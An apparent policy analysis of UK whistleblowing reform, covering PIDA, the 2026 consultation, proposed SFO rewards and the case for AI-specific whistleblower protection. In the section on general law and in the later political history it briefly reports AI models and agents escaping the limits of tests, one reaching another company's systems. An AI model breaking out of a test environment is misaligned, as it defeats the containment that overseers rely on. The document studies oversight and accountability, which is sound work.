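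AI may pose a serious risk before any legal rule forbids it. An engineer who believes a new model is dangerous may still be able to rely on the category covering danger to health or safety, but the answer to this question could determine how safely staff at AI companies can report less direct risks.

The government does not propose to remove the public interest test, but it is considering clearer guidance on how the test applies. This should help with the vagueness that whistleblowers, employers and regulators complained of in the 2023 review. But guidance cannot bind a tribunal, so a worker who relied on it could still lose. Tribunals may also need the test to filter claims, now that more people plead whistleblowing in ordinary employment disputes.

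### Going to a regulator or a union

*Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the government's guidance, states that a worker who reports to a regulator must reasonably believe the information is substantially true. This condition does not apply when a worker tells a manager.

The government is considering whether to drop the requirement that workers who report to a regulator reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true, which does not apply when they report to their employer. For example, a junior accountant might notice that her company pays a consultant abroad large round sums for which she can find no invoices. The payments might be bribes, or the invoices might be in a file she cannot open. She may well have reasonable grounds to think the payments tend to show bribery, but hesitate to say she believes the allegation is substantially true. At present she is safer raising it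 with the company, even though the company may be paying the bribes. The change would let her take her suspicion to the right regulator on almost the same terms.

This would help people who see only part of the evidence, as most junior staff do, but it would probably also bring regulators more weak reports. The matter would apparently still have to fall within the regulator's remit, so a worker who chose the wrong regulator could still lose protection. Osborne Clarke mentions no new obligation on regulators to investigate the reports they receive.

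PIDA has no separate route for disclosures to trade unions, and few people who take a worry to their union representative will know this. A worker who tells a union official is protected if the employer's procedure allows it, or if the official is a lawyer giving legal advice. Otherwise the disclosure has to meet the strict conditions for telling outsiders such as journalists.

The government is asking about an express route to unions. This would let workers get help early, when many do not yet know their rights. A union representative could help a worker turn a vague complaint into specific facts, record it and choose the right regulator. However, unions cannot demand an employer's documents or order it to fix anything, and workers at companies without a recognised union would gain much less.

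### Two weeks to apply for interim relief

Employees who allege they were dismissed for whistleblowing have seven days to apply for interim relief, and the government is considering extending this to 14. The extra week would give more people time to find a lawyer, or at least to gather their emails and prepare a clear account, which should slightly improve their chances.

The extension is a sensible but small change. It would not relax the "pretty good chance" test or let workers apply while they still have their jobs, and Osborne Clarke lists neither change among the options. It would also bring more applications to tribunals already dealing with a surge of them.

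### No known proposal for an Office

Neither the government's description of the consultation in *Whistleblowing* nor Osborne Clarke's summary mentions an independent Office of the Whistleblower or any other central body, though the 36-page paper may discuss the idea in passing.

Ministers knew of the proposal for an Office of the Whistleblower, because *Appendices A to K* of Grant Thornton's research records several versions of it. Campaigners can still argue for an Office in their responses, since the government has asked for views on how the whole framework operates. A duty with civil penalties also needs an enforcer, which gives them a practical argument. A body created to check employers' procedures and fine the worst offenders would be much smaller than the Office in the 2022 bill, but Parliament could add to its powers later.

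Osborne Clarke's list also leaves out the rule that a disclosure must be the only or principal reason for a dismissal, who has to prove that reason, and legal aid. Changes to these would affect whether whistleblowers win. If the government adopted every option on the list, many more warnings would get a response and somewhat more people would have rights, but a whistleblower facing retaliation would still have to sue, usually at their own expense, and wait for years.

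### The proposed Serious Fraud Office rewards

The reward scheme originated separately, in the second part of Fisher's review of fraud offences, which the Home Office announced in April 2025. *Whistleblower Rewards May Soon Materialize In UK* (Grodecki, 2025) describes the review as the first independent review of fraud legislation since 1986. Its remit included a detailed evaluation of incentives for criminal informants and whistleblowers, and the SFO announced that it would argue for them. In July 2026 Fisher recommended allowing prosecutors to offer these incentives (Coyle, 2026, *Give UK fraud enforcers whistleblowing incentive powers, Fisher report urges*).

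Under the government's plan, the SFO could reward information about serious fraud, bribery or corruption. The information would have to be significant and original, and lead to successful enforcement against a company. That could mean a conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company avoids trial by meeting conditions such as paying a penalty, compensating victims and improving its controls. The whistleblower would receive a share of the company's fine or penalty. The government has not decided the percentage or whether to cap the payment.

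The cap could matter more than the percentage. If a bookkeeper reported bribery at a construction company and the company later paid a £40 million penalty, a 10% share would be worth £4 million and a 30% share £12 million. With a cap of £1 million, she would get £1 million in either case.

A whistleblower who reports bribery would also carry most of the risk. She might be right and still receive nothing because the Serious Fraud Office already knew, lacked the staff to pursue the case or could not prove the company's guilt. If only an executive was convicted, she would apparently get no reward, because payment depends on enforcement against a company. Even a successful case could take years, so she could not rely on the money for rent after losing her job.

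Whistleblowers would not have to be workers to qualify for a reward, and they could live anywhere. An accountant in Glasgow could claim one even though the SFO has no jurisdiction in Scotland. A self-employed consultant who reports a client could also claim, and might receive millions of pounds but have no claim under PIDA if the client ended the contract in retaliation. Extending PIDA to more groups would reduce this mismatch.

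The government also asks whether to create new criminal offences. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *'Moral hazard'*, reports that these could cover false reports and the harassment of whistleblowers under the scheme. A false-reporting offence should apply only to people who know that what they report is untrue. If it also covered honest mistakes, it would deter the cautious insiders the SFO most wants to hear from. A harassment offence would resemble the one in the 2022 bill, but as described it would protect only people who report under the SFO's scheme. A manager who harassed a nurse for reporting unsafe staffing would still face only a tribunal claim against himself or the hospital.

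### Existing reward schemes

Britain already pays some informants. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) has long had the power to do so, but WilmerHale's *Budget 2025* (2025) notes that HMRC did not publicise its old scheme widely and paid out only £852,000 in the 2024 tax year. HMRC published the terms of a much more generous scheme in November 2025. The new scheme took effect on 6 April 2026, according to a second article by Pinsent Masons.

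Under the terms in HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, a person could receive between 15% and 30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if their information leads to the collection of at least £1.5 million. The smallest reward on that scale is £225,000, more than a quarter of everything HMRC paid to informants in the 2024 tax year. But rewards are at HMRC's discretion, so meeting the threshold does not guarantee one.

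The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can pay for information about cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. In 2023 it raised its maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000. Unlike HMRC's percentage-based reward, this maximum does not grow with the size of the case, so someone who exposes an enormous cartel could earn about as much as someone whose report to HMRC only just passes its threshold.

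| Scheme | Information that can earn a reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SFO (proposed) | Significant and original, leading to successful enforcement against a company | A share of the fine or penalty; percentage and cap undecided |
| HMRC | Leads to the collection of at least £1.5 million in tax | 15% to 30% of the tax, at HMRC's discretion |
| CMA | Concerns a cartel | Up to £250,000, at the CMA's discretion |
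| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Leads to sanctions of more than $1 million | 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected |

HMRC's rules on who cannot receive a reward give some idea of the choices the SFO faces. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) lists the excluded groups as people who planned or took part in the tax evasion, people legally required to disclose the information or forbidden from disclosing it, and people acting for someone else. HMRC accepts anonymous reports but does not pay for them.

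Refusing to pay people who helped with a fraud may deter those who often know most about it, but paying them in full would let them profit twice. The SFO could offer minor participants a smaller share and exclude the organisers. Refusing to pay anonymous informants is easier to justify, because the SFO has to know whom it is paying, but it makes confidentiality very important. Those who most fear retaliation will want to be sure that the SFO will not reveal their names to their employer.

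### The objections to paying

Jo Mackie, a partner at the law firm Michelmores, told Ward-Brennan that the scheme is "fundamentally flawed" because it creates a moral hazard, in that people will always question a paid whistleblower's motives. Other lawyers worried about how juries would react to a witness with a financial interest.

The jury problem is serious because the reward would depend on the result. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to make the jury sure that the defendant is guilty. A defence barrister could ask the whistleblower how much they stood to receive if the company was convicted. The answer might be several million pounds, which would make even a truthful witness look less reliable.

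The objection matters less if the SFO does not need the whistleblower as a witness. A tip can lead investigators to emails, contracts and bank records, which the jury can judge directly. Juries already hear from accomplices who have agreed to testify in return for a shorter sentence, and judges can warn jurors to be careful with such evidence. A deferred prosecution agreement needs a judge's approval but no jury. The objection is therefore strongest in cases that rest on one person's account of a conversation. It still matters somewhat in other cases, because a company that expects the SFO's main witness to perform badly has less reason to agree to a penalty.

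Rewards based on the size of a fine could also tempt someone to let a fraud grow before reporting it. The requirement for original information discourages waiting, since a colleague might report first and leave them with nothing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investment law, can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. The SFO could copy that rule.

Ian Hargreaves, a partner at Quillon Law, told Ward-Brennan that many people see whistleblowing as a public and social duty, not a way to make a profit. That is a reasonable view of how people ought to behave, but a weaker argument against payment, because whistleblowers often lose their careers and a reward may be the only way they recover what they lost. Parliament accepted in 1998 that whistleblowers should not lose protection for hoping for a reward provided by legislation.

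Companies worry more that an employee who could earn millions by going to the SFO may not tell the compliance department first, and that the company would then lose its chance to stop the fraud early. But according to Osborne Clarke, the consultation paper acknowledges that incentives may encourage businesses to find and report wrongdoing sooner, presumably because they fear that an employee will report it first.

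Paid schemes also attract poor information. Pinsent Masons warned of this before the consultation, and Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* (2026) lists opportunistic reports and strain on staff among the risks of HMRC's scheme. The SFO's plan would pay only for reports that lead to successful enforcement, but staff would still have to read the worthless ones.

### Evidence from the United States

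The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, published the main British study of these schemes in December 2024. According to TLT's *Adopting a system of financial rewards for whistleblowers in the UK*, RUSI concluded that well-implemented rewards increase reporting to law enforcement, deter crime and strengthen companies' compliance. The law firm Ashurst adds that RUSI found that internal as well as external whistleblowing increased. If that held in Britain, it would answer much of the concern about companies' own reporting channels.

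RUSI also thought that rewards would not work without laws against retaliation, strict limits on when a regulator can reveal a whistleblower's identity, and a regulator that acts on reports and punishes employers who retaliate. It also recommended an efficient "Office of the Whistleblower", a unit inside the regulator that would process submissions. This would be much smaller than the independent body British campaigners want, and the SFO could set one up without resolving whether the UK should have an independent body.

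American awards are very large by British standards. The SEC has run its programme since 2011, according to DLA Piper (2025), and WilmerHale reports that it paid one whistleblower $279 million. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), made 105 awards totalling $123.5 million in the year to September 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *New HMRC reward scheme for whistleblowers introduced*. These awards were about 26% of the $474.7 million collected using the informants' information.

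These figures show that informants can help a government collect a lot of money, but not how many would have come forward without a reward or how much the IRS would have found anyway. The IRS received 5,646 submissions in the same year, about 54 for each award. This is not a true success rate, because awards usually come years after the report, but it suggests that most people who report will never be paid and that a British whistleblower has little reason to expect a reward.

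The SEC is also an imperfect model for the SFO because it brings civil cases, many of which settle, and does not have to persuade a criminal jury. The US Department of Justice's three-year pilot, which DLA Piper describes, is a closer comparison because the department prosecutes crimes, but the pilot is much newer than the SEC's programme.

More information will help only if the SFO can use it. In 2024–25 it handled 153 reports from people who gave their names and opened eight new investigations from all sources. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that a 100% "action rate" for those reports would be little guide to what became of them, and wants the SFO to publish how many led to intelligence or casework. Many of the reports may have been weak or belonged with another authority, so the SFO did not necessarily neglect good information. But an agency that opens eight investigations a year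 could easily receive more good tips than it can pursue, and some whistleblowers would then have taken a risk without any result.

### Who would benefit, and the response so far

Rewards would not help most whistleblowers. Protect notes that they make sense only where an enforcement body collects substantial fines, and that they would not be relevant to most callers to its advice line. For example, a care worker who reports neglect may prevent great harm without the report leading to a fine that could fund a reward.

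Grant Thornton's *The evolving role of whistleblowing* also reports that research consistently finds people keep quiet because they fear reprisals and doubt that the business will deal with the problem. A large enough payment might persuade people to risk reprisals, but it would not make reprisals less likely. The employer duty more directly addresses the doubt that the business will act. In a separate statement on rewards, Protect asks for penalties for employers who retaliate, a duty of care on regulators, and published examples of how an authority calculates its payments. Publishing these examples would cost little and would help people judge whether reporting was worth the risk.

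Lawyers are divided on the SFO scheme. Those Ward-Brennan interviewed on the day the consultation opened were mostly sceptical. Seven weeks later, Hodge (2026), in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, found white-collar crime lawyers who considered it a significant and "inevitable" step. The difference may reflect which lawyers each reporter interviewed. Before the consultation, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons had expected the SFO to move in stages, perhaps with a pilot after the consultation. A pilot would be a sensible way to find out how much useful information payments bring in, provided it lasted long enough for some cases to finish.

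The SFO also needs a permanent director to run any such scheme. Nick Ephgrave, who had pressed for whistleblower rewards, stepped down earlier in 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* expect the plan to influence who succeeds him, because it will need the new director's full support.

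## What AI-specific protection would add

The government's question about AI risks matters most to people who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A rule for them could make clear that the law protects warnings about dangers no statute forbids, and could give them an official recipient who understands the technology. It would add less in Britain than in the United States, where most of the proposals come from, because PIDA already contains several of the protections American campaigners want. Unless the rule also changed the remedies, a whistleblower who lost her job would still wait a long time for a tribunal.

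Suppose an AI company in London tests whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though no statute requires the test. The model gives enough help to fail. An engineer at the company then learns that the company has told the government the model passed.

### Why general law may not be enough

The engineer has no obvious breach of AI law to report. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important gap in California's general whistleblowing statute, which protects only reports that someone has broken a law or regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a survey that found many other whistleblowing laws also focus on reports of lawbreaking.

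PIDA is wider because its list includes danger to health or safety. But the usual examples are immediate and physical. Acas' *What someone can whistleblow about* gives the example of an employer forcing staff to serve contaminated food. A frontier model may create a small chance of an enormous disaster, and PIDA covers future harm only if it is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If a tribunal applied that reading to the engineer, who might put the chance of a deliberate epidemic at 2%, she might not be protected. She could reply that releasing the model endangers people now, just as driving with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians even if most journeys end safely. That seems a good argument, but she would have to risk her job before finding out whether a tribunal agreed.

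Another item on the list might cover her case. If the company lied to win or keep a public contract, it may have committed fraud. If it had promised in a contract to share accurate results, it broke a legal obligation. If it gave officials a false answer voluntarily, it may have done neither.

Outsiders would struggle to discover the lie without her, because the company runs the test and keeps the results. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* gives the real example of Meta, whose chatbots had held romantic conversations with children. Journalists had already reported similar behaviour, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it was a fault or a policy. Then Reuters obtained an internal document showing that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved rules that allowed it.

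The engineer also has no obvious regulator to tell, because technology has no specific prescribed person. The closest fit may be the Health and Safety Executive or her local council, which enforce workplace safety law, including where work puts the public at risk. Neither is well placed to judge whether a language model can help someone make a weapon. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that researches AI risks, has the expertise but is not a regulator.

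Outside evaluators have even less protection. AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before release, and a tester might notice that the company reported only the favourable results. Someone employed by a testing organisation is a worker there, so PIDA protects her if her employer punishes her. She can also make a protected disclosure to the AI company, but if it responds by ending her access to its models, she probably has no claim against it. A self-employed tester with several clients may have no whistleblowing claim against anyone.

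### The case for relying on general law

British law already covers much of this situation. The engineer is an employee, and the failed biological weapons test gives her strong grounds for a reasonable belief that the model is dangerous. She should easily meet the public interest test. A tribunal might well find that she had made a protected disclosure. A broader reading of "likely" would protect other engineers without a new statute.

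General reform could deal with much of the rest. Extending PIDA to contractors would help outside evaluators as well as other contractors. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's separate consultation on employment status could also affect which self-employed testers count as workers. A duty on employers to follow up warnings would apply to large enough AI companies even if it didn't mention AI.

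AI-specific protection also risks fragmenting the law. American private-sector workers have no general federal whistleblowing law. They rely on separate statutes for railways, food safety, finance and other fields, and on state laws that differ widely, which LawAI describes as a patchwork. The boundaries of such laws also cause litigation. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a bill before the US Congress, cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Two senators complained in 2010 that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. A British law for "frontier AI developers" would invite similar disputes. It might protect an engineer who builds a model but not a bank employee who finds that the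 same model is approving fraudulent payments.

The health and safety category has limits that a more generous tribunal could not remove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test by exploiting an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have been warning about damage to another firm's computers, which does not necessarily endanger anyone's health. She might also have been unable to point to a crime, since computer offences generally depend on what a person intends or knows.

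Evidence from other industries can help in designing a new law, but there isn't much of it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing of any kind, and only one other paper dedicated to whistleblower policy for AI. Nobody can yet show that an AI-specific law would lead more AI staff to speak up than an improved general law would.

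Overall, the objections are stronger against a separate AI whistleblowing statute than against adding AI risks to PIDA. An amendment would keep PIDA's case law, remedies and coverage of the rest of the economy.

### What a drafter has to decide

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the most detailed set of options. The guide was published in July by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group. It was written for American legislators, so some of its recommendations would change little in Britain.

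The most important choice is which risks count. Ganz and Koch prefer a broad category of dangers to public health, safety or national security, whatever their cause. Their second choice is a numerical threshold, such as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. They advise against also listing how the harm must come about. Such a list can miss cases like LawAI's example of a company that hides test results showing that its model can teach terrorists to make conventional explosives. An early version of California's law would probably not have protected an employee who reported this, because the harm did not arise in one of the specified ways.

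PIDA already covers danger to a single person, so replacing its current test with a threshold of 50 casualties would weaken protection, though adding the threshold would do no harm. The London engineer would benefit more from a ban on punishing people who report that a company has given a public body false information about a safety test. She could then rely on two documents that contradict each other and would not have to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

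Drafters also have to decide whether protection should depend on how the company responded. The US bill protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues want to remove those words because an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. The London company could argue, for example, that it had already scheduled another test.

Ganz and Koch would protect employees, board members, job applicants, contractors, organisations that assess AI risks, people who help a whistleblower, and some relatives and co-workers. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting outsiders if the developer gave them access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement. This would cover a university researcher testing an unreleased model without pay, but not someone who probed a public chatbot on their own initiative. Sayidali and colleagues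 point out, however, that a company can cut off or sue independent testers like this too.

The guide also recommends protecting "duty speech", meaning warnings that are part of someone's job. This matters in America because an employer can argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her job and so is not protected. PIDA has no exception for such warnings, so Britain could leave out this provision.

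The belief test has to suit dangers whose likelihood nobody can measure. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports a looser proposal, under which the whistleblower need only reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less probable. This would avoid the problem with "likely" but might protect too many disclosures, since almost any leak about a dangerous model could reduce the risk slightly. Requiring a reasonable belief that the system creates a serious risk would be a better compromise. It would protect an engineer who thinks there is a 2% chance of an epidemic, but not a colleague who merely dislikes the product.

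Who receives a report affects safety as well as fairness, because a disclosure about a dangerous model may contain trade secrets or details that would help someone reproduce the danger. LawAI therefore favours a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive material securely. Ganz and Koch add that the recipient needs technical AI expertise and deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback. The case-study paper describes a more ambitious body, much like an Office of the Whistleblower for one industry, that would receive and investigate tips and offer whistleblowers money or protection.

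The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* observes that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to oversee AI. The AI Security Institute would understand the engineer's report better than those regulators would. But it relies on AI companies' cooperation to test their models, and the companies might become less open with it if it also received accusations against them. A small separate team for disclosures would reduce that risk.

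Ganz and Koch recommend against protecting disclosures to the public because no American law protects them. But in their analysis of the US bill with Gitau and Sayidali, also published in July, they recommend protecting such disclosures if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. PIDA already protects some public disclosures under similar conditions, and an AI-specific clause should not remove that protection.

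Some of the remedies respond to how AI companies pay and hire their staff. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. At Anthropic, another frontier developer, engineers' median pay is about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, according to self-reported figures. American courts disagree about whether a whistleblower can recover shares they had not yet received. British tribunals would also struggle to value shares in a private company, even though their awards are uncapped. Parliament could at least state that taking away shares counts as detriment.

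Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work for whistleblowers whose employer withdraws its sponsorship in retaliation. Britain has the same problem, because a sponsored worker who loses a job usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. A tribunal hearing held two years after the worker had left would be of little use to them.

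The proposals on proof and penalties are less specific to AI. The guide recommends presuming retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of their disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. They also want to ban agreements that discourage whistleblowing, even if the employer never enforces them. PIDA voids such terms when they would stop a protected disclosure, but does not penalise a company for writing them. An engineer who does not know the clause is void may stay silent, so the company has little reason to remove it.

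The last choice is whether to require anonymous internal channels. Ganz and Koch want channels that are independent of executives and lawyers and overseen by the board, with monthly updates for the whistleblower. Such channels would help with mistakes that senior managers have not noticed. They would help the London engineer less, because if only six people saw the failed result, the company could probably guess who had reported it. She would also need to be sure that the board had not approved the false statement.

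### California, the European Union and Congress

Of the three main foreign models, only California's SB 53 is a finished law written specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the EU, whistleblowers can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the EU AI Office through an online tool opened in November 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the whistleblower directive starts to protect people who make such reports from retaliation. Before that, the directive covered only some AI-related matters, such as product safety and personal data.

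The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed very similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it had not become law when they wrote on 20 August.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and directive | US bill |
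|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI; a substantial and specific danger to which the company failed to respond appropriately; security failures that could let others acquire the technology |
| People | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and volunteers | Current and former employees; independent contractors |
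| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief |
| Recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority to act | Employer, national authorities or the EU AI Office; the public in some cases | Managers and colleagues with authority to act, federal authorities, and Congress |
| Remedies | Court action, including early injunctions, and legal fees | Set by national law, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and other compensation |
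| Internal channels | Anonymous channel with monthly updates | Required at 50 or more workers; each country decides whether to require anonymous reporting | Not required |

The US bill would also let a whistleblower take a case to federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided it within 180 days, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper in favour of the bill. Many claimants in British tribunals wait longer than that for a decision.

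SB 53's whistleblowing section covers the fewest people. It would probably exclude an engineer in California who worked on making a model faster and saw the false test report by chance. She could still rely on California's general statute, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, because SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

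Rules against misleading the authorities would help AI whistleblowers in the EU and the US. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and developers can be fined for giving the European Commission misleading information. Lying to the US federal government about something within its authority is generally a crime, so the US AI whistleblower bill would protect someone who reported such a lie about an AI model. Britain has no equally general offence.

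Copying the EU's link between AI law and whistleblowing law would therefore achieve nothing in Britain until Parliament passed AI rules that a company could break. PIDA would then protect workers who reported a breach, even without a special clause, because it already covers breaches of legal obligations. A short provision against giving public bodies false information about AI safety tests might help the London engineer more than a long whistleblowing chapter.

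Foreign rules may already help the engineer, because PIDA covers breaches of other countries' laws as well as British ones. If her company is subject to California's SB 53, its false statement to British officials may break that law, and reporting it could qualify for protection under PIDA. The EU's AI Act might also help if the company sells the model in the EU and has misled the Commission too. But she should not need a lawyer who knows Californian law to find out whether she can safely warn her own government.

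### The engineer under four sets of rules

To compare the options, suppose Parliament adds two items to PIDA's list: a serious danger to the public from an AI system, and a false statement to a public body about such a danger. Suppose also that ministers name the AI Security Institute as a prescribed person and extend protection to anyone with access to a developer's systems under a written agreement. This hypothetical AI clause would leave tribunals and remedies unchanged.

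| Obstacle | Present law | Options in the 2026 consultation | The 2022 Office bill | AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lie may not be on the list of wrongdoing | Remains | Removed if the list is widened to cover it; guidance alone would only help | Reduced, because her report need only relate to a danger | Removed |
| No official recipient specialises in AI safety | Remains | No known change | Reduced, because the Office can take the report but may lack expertise | Removed |
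| The company can ignore her | Remains | Reduced by a duty to follow up | Reduced, because the Office can enforce its standards | Remains |
| She must fight retaliation herself | Remains | Remains, with more time to seek interim relief | Largely removed | Remains |
| An outside evaluator may have no claim against the company | Remains | Removed if protection extends to evaluators | Removed | Removed |
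| The company can still release the model | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Under present law, the engineer's easiest protected route is to tell her company, which already knows that the model failed. If she wants to tell the AI Security Institute, she probably has to meet PIDA's conditions for wider disclosures. One way is to report to the company before going to the Institute. The Institute is best placed to assess the information, so a tribunal would probably consider her choice reasonable. But she would have alerted her employer before anyone in government knew, and she would still depend on a tribunal accepting that her concern was on the list.

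The options in the consultation would improve the engineer's position somewhat. If her company had at least 50 employees, it would have to assess her report, though the people who made the false statement might choose who assessed it. If ministers dropped the requirement that whistleblowers believe their allegation is substantially true, a colleague who had seen only one suspicious graph could go to a regulator more safely, but the engineer would gain little because she has the full test result. An express route to a union could help her more, because an official could help her put the contradiction in writing before she approached anyone else.

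The Office would be most valuable to an employee after the company found out about her report. It could order interim relief while she was still employed, demand the original test records and make the company prove that any punishment was not for the report. It might also investigate what she reported if it thought there was a serious risk to the public. Its staff would need outside experts to interpret the test. The Office would normally refer the danger to a regulator, so the question of which regulator should handle it would remain.

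With the AI clause, she could send both documents straight to the Institute without telling her employer. She would need to reasonably believe that the allegation was substantially true, which the documents should allow. The disclosure might achieve much of its purpose even without a formal investigation, because officials would no longer be relying on a false result and could warn other departments or ask for a new test. But if the company dismissed her, she would have to win interim relief or wait for a tribunal hearing without a salary.

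None of the four would let officials stop the company from releasing the model. That would take a regulator with the power to require tests and restrict releases. The Office bill deals with retaliation and the AI clause with what she can report and to whom, so the two would work well together. Before either becomes law, ministers can name new prescribed persons and extend protection to outside evaluators by order. Only the change to the list of wrongdoing would then need an Act of Parliament.

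## Whether a UK AI bill will carry whistleblower protection

The government has no AI bill before Parliament and has set no date for one, so protection for people who report dangers at AI companies will probably have to come from another law. In November 2026 a committee of MPs named weak whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. Less than two weeks later, the prime minister indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislates. A change to employment law after the current consultation is now the most likely route. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could be quicker, but only if ministers accepted it.

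### Labour's promise and its delays

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which listed the new government's planned laws two weeks after the election, said more cautiously that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Neither mentioned whistleblowers.

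Even a bill with no whistleblowing clause would have helped whistleblowers, because PIDA would have covered reports that a company had broken the new rules.

The government repeatedly delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put it back, partly to align with the new Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would take at least another year. In December, a speaker in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025) asked whether ministers would commit to a bill at all, and whether it would require companies to evaluate frontier models in advance.

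In a written answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, restated the government's general approach that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. For example, the Care Quality Commission might look at how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, and the Financial Conduct Authority at how a bank uses a lending model. This approach works less well for the company that builds the general model underlying both tools, where an engineer would discover a failed safety test.

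The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI regulation bill. About a week later, an MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, and the minister replied that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief.

Pressure grew over the summer after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough or whether he was considering statutory rules (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had by then begun attending Cabinet as minister for AI under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

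### The committee that raised whistleblowing

In its whistleblowing consultation, which opened on 12 October 2026, the government asks whether PIDA's list of wrongdoing adequately covers risks from AI. On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the department responsible for PIDA, held a hearing on AI safety.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. The first had four researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. The second had representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third had the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior officials.

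Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, told MPs he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public. He also said some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

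This testimony has limits as evidence for a new law. Both men left OpenAI in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that its culture may have changed since. They also described pressure over what staff said publicly, not punishment for reporting wrongdoing. A company can usually legally withhold its own research, and PIDA would not make it publish. But a whistleblowing law could let a researcher safely take an unpublished forecast to an official who could understand it.

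The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI security risks the next day. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said that MPs had heard "whistleblower warnings" about catastrophic risks and that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

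The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, only five weeks after the hearing. The last of the ten gaps it lists is "Insufficient protection for whistleblowers". Labour, the governing party, has a majority on the committee, with seven members alongside two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

The report gives whistleblowers only about a page. Its summary does not specify which people a new law should protect or which body should receive their disclosures, and these are the hardest decisions for anyone drafting a clause. But the other nine gaps do a good deal to explain why whistleblowers matter:

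- no agreed definition of unacceptable harm or risk
- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
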